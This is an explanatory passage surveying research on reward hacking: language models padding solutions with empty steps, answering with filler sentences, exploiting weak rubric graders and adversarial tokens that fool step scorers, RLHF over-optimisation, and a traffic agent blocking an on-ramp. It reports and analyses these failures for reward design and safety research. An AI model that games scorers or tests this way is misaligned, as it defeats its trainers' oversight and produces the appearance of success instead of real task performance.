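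Osei also shows why the penalty works as intended in this world. Every piece of dirt that the sensor stops seeing has been delivered, covered, or picked up and never delivered. The rise in the sensor score over an episode therefore equals the number of deliveries plus penalised events. If a designer could cap the penalised events at K, deliveries would fall short of the rise in the sensor score by at most K. The equation is exact because the grid allows only two ways of cheating and Osei listed both.

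## Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution

A language model solving a mathematics problem can write anything, so no designer can list all the ways it could cheat, as Osei was able to do for the cleaning robot. The task reward is simple but sparse. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward if they match.

A process reward model gives earlier feedback. It is a second language model that reads the problem and the solution so far, and scores how likely the latest step is to be correct, typically from 0 to 1. Training one requires labelled steps. People labelled the steps in the PRM800K dataset by hand. A cheaper method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

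These scores work well for choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) scored 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept the one with the best steps. This gave the right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for the most common answer. A natural next step was using the same scores as rewards during training. The sum of the step scores is then the shaping term F, and the reward for a correct final answer is R.

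### Correct steps that go nowhere

In an early test of this idea, step rewards lowered a model's accuracy. Jiaxuan Gao (not the Gao of the over-optimisation study), Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. The model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.58% after training on the answer reward alone. When they also rewarded steps, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. They report that early figure because later ones were worse.

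The model had learned to write more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), without giving a formula. Much later, it wrote steps consisting of an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). The total return was 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by padding correct solutions by hand. Repeating a middle step or adding nonsense steps raised the total far above the original solution's. They conclude that the scorer could not identify meaningless repetition as poor. Their own example suggests a simpler problem, which is that a step rated almost certainly wrong still adds to the return because its score, 0.13, is positive.

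### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, Clip and Delta. Suppose a solution has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model can insert ten filler steps, each scoring 0.95, before the original last step.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total | Total with ten fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
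| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With plain scores, a padded solution with a wrong answer earns 12.7, and an unpadded one with the right answer earns 3.2 + 5 = 8.2. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. A filler step that scores above the threshold then adds nothing, and a nonsense step that scores 0.13 lowers the total by 0.67.

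Delta rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no step reward because the answer reward already covers it. In the example, the total is (0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.6 = 0.9, which is just the first step's score. The fillers' scores cancel in the same way, however many there are.

Under Delta, the F-return of any solution is the score of its first step, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss bound from the first section then implies that the best policy for the combined reward can lose at most 1 unit of task return. Since a correct answer is worth 5, that is at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. If first steps score 0.9, the maximum loss is 2 percentage points. With plain scores, only the maximum length of a reply limits the loss.

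The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, which leaves a small loophole. The return from any step onwards is that step's score plus the answer reward, except at the final step, where it is only the answer reward. A model about to finish can therefore gain up to 1 by writing a filler step first. Clipping the scores before taking differences closes the loophole, because a clipped score is never positive. This may be why combining Clip and Delta did best in training, at 31.44% against 30.30% for Clip alone and 30.68% for Delta alone, though the differences are small.

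Adding the repaired step reward to the answer reward also brings little gain. Across six Qwen models, it changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points. The repairs stopped the step reward from doing harm, but it is still not very useful for problems whose answers the designer already knows.

A simpler way to stop a bonus from accumulating is to give it only once. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning. Lines after the third earned nothing extra, so the model had little reason to pad its solutions. On 1,319 grade-school word problems, the trained model wrote about six lines on average. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic. This audit rules out only the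 crudest padding.

### Crediting the weakest step

When Cheng and colleagues chose among finished solutions, they judged each one by roughly its lowest step score, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. They blame the failures in training on the switch from the lowest score to the sum. In one of their examples, the model described its plan in three steps and then made mistakes in the calculation. Because the planning steps scored well and the mistaken steps scored badly, training on the sum made planning more likely and calculating less likely. The model was learning to plan without solving the problem.

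Their alternative defines the value of a solution as its lowest step score. Every step up to and including the weakest one receives that score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In practice they use a smooth approximation, a weighted sum of the step scores r with weights proportional to exp(−r/T) and T set to 0.1. For the four-step solution above, this gives 0.65, close to the minimum of 0.6. Adding ten filler steps raises it to 0.71, and no number of them could raise it above 0.95.

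They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With weakest-step credit and no answer reward, they report an average of 49.3%, although the five scores they list average 48.3%. That is the same as their result with the answer reward alone, but training with step scores took about 30% as many steps to reach it. Adding known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

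These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show that weakest-step credit eventually failed too. At training step 270 of the run without known answers, the step reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to send nothing. Adding a step to a solution can never raise its lowest step score and may reduce it, so the safest reply is a single step with nothing in it to get wrong.

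Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness with a different scorer. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, using the lowest step score in each solution as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The model answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the boat in CoastRunners, it received a shaping reward F without a task reward R. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable.

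### Valid padding and misjudged steps

Padding a solution with valid steps is a causal failure, because the added steps raise the total reward without bringing the model closer to the answer. "Understand pattern" contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for mistakes correctly gives it a high mark. Gao and colleagues' labelling method also favours such steps. It labels a step correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reaches the right answer, and an empty remark does not prevent that.

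The sampling test supports the same conclusion. Choosing the solutions with the best step scores from a large sample improved accuracy, but training a model to produce high scores reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the selection scored each solution by its weakest step, while the worst training failures came from summing the step scores.

In an extremal failure, the scorer would be accurate on ordinary solutions but wrong on text unlike anything in its training data. Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They trained a model using Skywork, a scorer that estimates the chance of success, with its score for the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When another model reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472.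 The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Since accuracy stayed so low, the other 57% can hardly be due to better reasoning.

Rewording ordinary solutions, by contrast, changed Skywork's score by only −0.02 on average. The scorer was sensitive to style in the text that training produced, but not in the ordinary solutions on which people would normally test it. One would expect this pattern from an extremal failure, but the test on ordinary solutions used a larger version of Skywork than the training run did. The larger version was also more resistant to a direct attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions, and found mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". On solutions not used in the search, the tokens raised the smaller scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger one's only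 from 0.320 to 0.377.

A designer can tell the two failures apart by having a reliable judge re-mark individual steps. If the judge agrees with the scorer, the fault lies in how the reward combines the marks, and clipping or differencing is the right repair. If the judge disagrees, the designer can then check the scorer on ordinary solutions. Marks that are accurate there but wrong on the trained model's output indicate an extremal failure. Clip and Delta restored accuracy, but this doesn't show which failure occurred, because both also limit how much a misjudged step can add to the reward.

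By this test, two similar-looking replies are classified as different kinds of failure. "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" opens many ordinary solutions and contains no error, so its high mark is fair and the failure is causal. "Happy Birthday" is probably unlike any step in the scorer's training data, so the failure is more likely extremal.

The natural remedy for misjudged steps is to train the scorer on more of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses one model to corrupt correct steps and trains the scorer to detect the errors. This cannot help against valid padding, which contains no errors. It might help with another failure that Cheng and colleagues saw, in a run that combined answer rewards with doubled step rewards. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. The scorer did not penalise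 the repetition, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to a lack of such examples in its training data. Withholding the answer reward from repetitive solutions helped little, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition measure missed.

### From steps to checklists

Many tasks have no final answer to check, so designers now often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The same two questions are whether the marks are correct and whether the total rewards good answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied them separately, using medical and scientific prompts.

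A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last checkpoint. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak grader made a few kinds of mistake, such as crediting a criterion that the answer only partly met, and the mix barely changed during training. This suggests that the model being trained was exploiting errors the grader had made from the start, which is closer to a causal failure than to a change of regime.

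Accurate grading did not solve the problem. After a model was trained with the stronger grader in medicine, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judge models worked without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model trained on such a rubric has an incentive to add material, as does a model rewarded for each valid step. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the preferences.

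Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step. It measures success by comparing the training grader with a stronger one on the same criteria, which can reveal incorrect marks but not a missing criterion. Removing criteria also cannot add a penalty for padding if the rubric has none. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both can change what the total score rewards, which is necessary to stop padding with valid but unnecessary steps.

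## A learned reward pushed too far: telling noise from a change of regime

The step scorers and graders in the previous section were learned models, and researchers could catch their errors by checking final answers or consulting a stronger grader. Most requests to a language model, such as requests for advice, have no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers therefore ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model is a network that gives each reply a score, and a language model is then trained to increase that score. Finding out how far training can increase the score before the replies get worse would require expensive human judgements at every stage.

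In a 2022 experiment on over-optimisation, Leo Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Others had often seen over-optimisation, but this seems to be the first careful measurement of it that anyone interpreted through the four Goodhart types.

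They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, training updates the model itself to increase the proxy's score.

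The whole reward in this experiment is a proxy, not a shaping term F added to a separate reward R, so the fitted numbers don't transfer to shaping terms. The reasoning about noise does transfer, because it applies to any score that training pushes up. When R is zero for nearly every attempt, an added F also provides almost all of the training signal, much as the proxy does here.

### What noise alone can do

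Suppose that a reply's proxy score M is its true quality G plus an independent error. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, G with variance σ² and the error with variance τ². To find the average quality of replies that score m, take the remainder G − kM and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with M. Their covariance is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero when k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score, and

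expected G at score m = m × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If quality has a variance of 1, a reply with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4 when the noise variance is 0.25, and 1.5 when the noise variance is 1. The regressional failure is the gap between the proxy score and the expected quality, which is 0.6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

Noise of this kind can never make expected quality fall as the proxy score rises, because each extra point of proxy score adds k points of expected quality, and k is positive and the same at every score. The formula also implies that expected quality stays in a fixed proportion to the proxy score. If quality drops below that proportion, something other than this noise is affecting it, even if quality is still rising. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for small, bounded errors. In their data the gold score rose and then fell, so this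 model of noise cannot be the full explanation.

The formula also shows how an accurate task reward helps. Suppose that R measures the goal exactly, F has a noise variance of 1, and training uses R + F. Half of that sum equals the goal plus half of F's error, so its noise variance is 0.25. The expected goal is then 2.4 when the half-sum is 3, compared with 1.5 when F alone is 3.

### The two fitted curves

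Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The first curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and still fitted when used to predict the results up to n = 60,000. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

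Larger proxies had a smaller β, so training could push them further. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These are averages over many prompts, and the path for a single prompt is much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90) but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model, itself a proxy for human judgement, scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between the gold model and human judgement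 as the main limitation of their work.

### Are α and β two kinds of failure?

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the gold score has a component that also does so, with slope α. Gao and colleagues treat the difference between the two slopes as regressional failure. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation moves replies away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that learned to score longer answers higher will keep doing so past the point where length helps.

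The regressional reading of α is the weaker of the two. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the gap between proxy and goal depends on the proxy's units and offset. In the example with a noise variance of 1, a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5. Halving all the proxy scores removes the gap, because a score of 1.5 then predicts a quality of 1.5, but the proxy is as noisy as before. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies so that the predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible on held-out pairs. That should have removed much of any gap due to noise, so any remaining gap may have another source.

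The reinforcement-learning curve raises a further difficulty. Its α is the ratio of the gold score to d at d = 1, not a slope, and the curve's slope at d = 0 is infinite. The point where d = 1 depends on the unit, so measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats raises α/β by about 0.18 without changing the training. A single α also fitted all the proxy sizes in these runs, whereas one would expect a larger, more accurate proxy to have less noise. Causal failure would look much the same as noise in these data, so α could reflect some of both.

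The case for β is better, and they derived a prediction that others can test. If β comes from unfamiliar replies, collecting new comparisons on the current model's replies and retraining the proxy should help. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay constant, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

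Retraining therefore adds βd log k and leaves the α part alone. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model, smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. This fits the extremal reading and roughly fits the logarithm. But their best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so its last proxy had trained on four times as much data as its first, and more data by itself reduces over-optimisation. Adding the same number of comparisons on the original model's replies would show how much of the decrease came from the extra data alone.

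### The KL penalty as a shaping term

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues write it as part of the reward, so that a reply y to a prompt x earns

proxy score − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives this reply and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. The second part is a shaping term. Its average is −λ times the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and negative otherwise. It differs from the progress bonuses in earlier sections because the same reply earns a different amount as the policy changes.

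The KL penalty isn't potential-based either, and it is meant to change the best policy. The best policy under the penalised reward multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(score/λ), up to a constant. With λ = 0.5, if one reply scores one point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is 7.4 times what it was under the reference policy. The loss bound from the first section limits the resulting loss in proxy score to λ times the reduction in KL divergence. The designer accepts that loss because the proxy is unreliable far from the reference policy.

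Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They left the penalty out of their other experiments, but caution that the result may depend on the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

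The designer wants the policy to stay where the proxy is accurate, and KL divergence is only a stand-in for that. It can therefore fail too, and how badly it fails depends on the proxy's rarest errors.

### Errors with heavy tails

The variance formula assumed normal errors, which are very rarely large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

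When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference policy by making extreme scores less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the new policy raises it to 1/t. For t = 100, the chance goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, which adds about 1.5 to the average score at a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. For t = 10,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0017 nats. If the chance under the reference policy is instead e^(−t), a light tail, raising it to 1/t takes close to one nat at both thresholds. A policy that exploits a heavy tail can therefore behave almost exactly like the reference policy, apart from a few replies with enormous scores. If the true goal has a light tail, its average barely moves even when the average score is huge.

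Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the expected goal grow without limit when the goal and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit. The tails matter in the same way if one keeps only the replies whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average goal of those replies returns to its original level as the threshold rises, so noise alone can make the goal rise and then fall.

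Error that is independent of the goal cannot push the goal below its starting level, because a better reply is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold and to win a best-of-n contest. So if the goal does fall below that level, the errors must depend on the quality of the reply. The best-of-n curve falls below the starting level once d exceeds α/β. If a fitted curve falls that low only when extrapolated beyond the data, it is weaker evidence that the errors depend on quality.

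Kwa and colleagues tested which tails occur in practice by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, one based on Pythia and one called Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, more than choosing the best of 60,000 replies, and would raise the average score by about 0.02. They conclude that the decline in the 2022 experiment probably came from dependence between error and quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

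One of their footnotes has an example of how little dependence this takes. Quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. If it lies between −1 and 1, the proxy adds a normal error with variance 4, and otherwise the proxy is exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Working the example through, replies with a proxy score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while replies with a score above 4 average 0.32, because more than 99% of them are middling replies with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit at very high scores as 0. It should be 1, but the quality still stops growing while the score goes on rising.)

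This example doesn't fit neatly as either regressional or extremal failure. The error is unbiased noise, which suggests regressional failure. But the relation between score and quality changes with the score, and staying at moderate scores would avoid the harm, which both suggest extremal failure. A rise and fall on a graph is not enough to decide between them. That requires measuring the errors at different levels of quality and on the replies that optimisation produces.

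### Strong, weak and benign

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It models optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and classifies what happens as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Average goal | Correlation of goal and proxy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum | Stays positive |
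| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Shrinks to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

The labels describe how bad the result is, not what caused it. The case that Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic" is only "weak" here, because the goal returns to its original level rather than falling to its minimum.

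If the goal and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance, the average goal grows in proportion to the threshold, with slope

(σ² + c)/(σ² + τ² + 2c).

With a goal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8 for c = 0 (as before), 0.73 for c = 0.2 and 0.94 for c = −0.2. The goal continues to grow, even though the correlation shrinks towards zero as the remaining scores get closer together. A low correlation among the highest-scoring replies is therefore not, by itself, a sign of harm.

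The numerator, σ² + c, is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy. If the two are positively correlated at the start, the slope is positive, and this simple kind of dependence cannot make the goal fall. So if dependence caused the decline in the 2022 experiment, as Kwa and colleagues think, the dependence must have changed along the scale. Such a change is close to what "extremal" means, and supports the reading of β.

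Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of strong failure. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail, but very large errors occur almost only when the goal is close to zero. Above a high threshold m, the average goal is about 1/m^(b−1) in the simplest version, where a larger b means a lighter tail. For m = 10, it is about 0.01 when b = 3 and 0.001 when b = 4. Lighter tails make this failure worse, the reverse of what happens with independent errors, because a light-tailed error becomes very large only when the goal is even closer to zero. This is a single constructed example, and it describes a limit that real training may never approach, but it shows that a designer needs to know which replies get the large errors as well as how large those errors can be.

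None of this covers causal failure. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi address it separately in *On the strength of goodhart's law* and distinguish three causal structures, including the familiar one in which goal and proxy share a common cause.

### Experiments on newer models

The basic pattern extends beyond the models of 2022. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also declines at high KL divergence under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

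Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the gold score first rises in proportion to d. In their model, the qualities of possible replies are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a policy learns about them from C comparisons. Its gain at KL divergence K is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pC)}),

where p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller quantity, the limit grows as √K, which is d. Beyond that, only more comparisons raise it, and they do so very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

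Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log C, with an R² of 0.992. Plain log C did almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to C fitted badly (0.571). The bound explains why the gold score levels off but not why it would decline, since a policy that has used up the information in the comparisons could stay where it is. The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained on the proxy.

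Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with judges of up to 14 billion parameters choosing the better of two. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the gold judge. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the stories' gold Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training.

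Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the better-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. If the errors were independent noise of the same kind in every judge, the more accurate judge should have done better. The reversal suggests that errors on new stories mattered more than errors on the fixed set, as in an extremal failure. Raychev and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they had been trained.

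They also varied the DPO setting that, like a KL penalty, keeps the policy near the reference. The weakest of five settings gave the highest gold rating, with a peak of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Over the range they tested, keeping the policy closer to the reference mostly prevented improvement that weaker settings allowed.

The gold judge may have been part of the problem. It was itself a verdict-only model from the same family as the verdict-only judge, so it may have shared that judge's biases. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the verdict-only judge's peak opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from both kinds of training, it picked those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

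## A traffic controller with the wrong mix of rewards

The reward models in the previous section picked up their errors from data, but designers also introduce errors when they choose the terms and weights of a hand-written reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied such errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used several simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules and insulin dosing. For each task, they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty versions, then trained agents on the faulty ones.

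"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts faults in rewards into three kinds. A reward can combine the right terms with the wrong weights, use the wrong variable, or measure the right variable over too narrow a scope. For example, the designer of a traffic controller might penalise hard braking too lightly, reward average speed when the aim is short journeys, or measure speed only near one junction.

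They also varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its network, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at the same point. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count five of the nine faulty rewards as cases of reward hacking, where an agent does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

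### Cars held at the on-ramp

In the traffic task, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers to help regulate the flow. The aim is to keep the total commute time of all vehicles low, but the faulty reward is their average speed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained controllers on the same task. When rewarded for average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then moved freely while the cars on the ramp stood still, and the average speed went up.

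Closing the ramp can raise the average speed even as it increases total commute time. Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and 10 on the ramp. If everyone merges, all 50 travel at 16 metres per second and take 75 seconds each to cover 1,200 metres, or 3,750 seconds in total. If the ramp is closed, the 40 highway cars travel at 24 metres per second and the other 10 at zero, for an average of 19.2. The highway cars now need only 2,000 seconds in total, but the ramp cars add 10 seconds to the total for every second they wait. After about three minutes the blockade has added more time than it saved, and after ten minutes the total is 8,000 seconds. A stationary car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing.

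Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward of −2.28 thousand with human-like driving and −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse, after training on average speed alone. A controller trained directly on commute time reached −0.93 thousand. In the insulin task, where the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin, the true reward fell from −72.6 thousand to −599.0 thousand. These figures compare trained agents with a reference policy, not smaller agents with larger ones, but they give an idea of how much true reward an agent can lose once it finds the exploit.

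The traffic failure fits the second form of extremal failure, a change of regime. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. As long as every car keeps moving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys, and Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that correlation in data from human-like driving. When one road flows and the other is shut, average speed no longer reflects the delay. The failure could also be called causal, since the controller raised the average by taking cars out of the traffic instead of improving it, and ordinary traffic at the same speed would presumably have had short commutes. But speed was a sound guide up to a point here, whereas the circling bicycle lost time from its first detour. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on speed but penalised departures from human-like driving, the true reward improved to −1.15 thousand, roughly half the commute penalty of the human-like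 drivers.

The abrupt change at a threshold in capability shows that weaker agents could not find or carry out the blockade, but not that the relation between speed and commute time breaks down at that same threshold. Either way, tests on a smaller agent may give a designer no warning about a larger one. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed automatic detection of aberrant policies as a research task and supplied some baseline detectors.

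### Reward pairs that can never be hacked

Average speed tracked commute time well enough to look reasonable, but not closely enough to be safe. Skalse and colleagues start from the strictest possible standard for how closely two rewards must agree. They call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the first reward and lowers the second, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

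Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the designer's proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (true value 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If it rewards all rooms equally, but the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

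Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot makes fixed choices. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, a robot that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic earns an average of 0.5, the same as under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher value.

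Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once an agent may act at random. Suppose two rewards never disagree about a pair of policies, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Suppose the agent picks between these two at the start of each episode, following the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the return rises steadily under both rewards, so under each reward, any policy π has the same return as one of these mixtures. If the two values of p differed, say 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second, the mixture with p = 0.5 would have a higher return than π under the first reward and a lower one under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

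The result extends to policies that randomise at each step rather than once at the start. It also holds for some restricted sets of policies, such as those that are nearly optimal for the proxy or those that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable pair of reward functions that rank the policies differently, but agents that learn by making small adjustments to their action probabilities do not choose from a short list.

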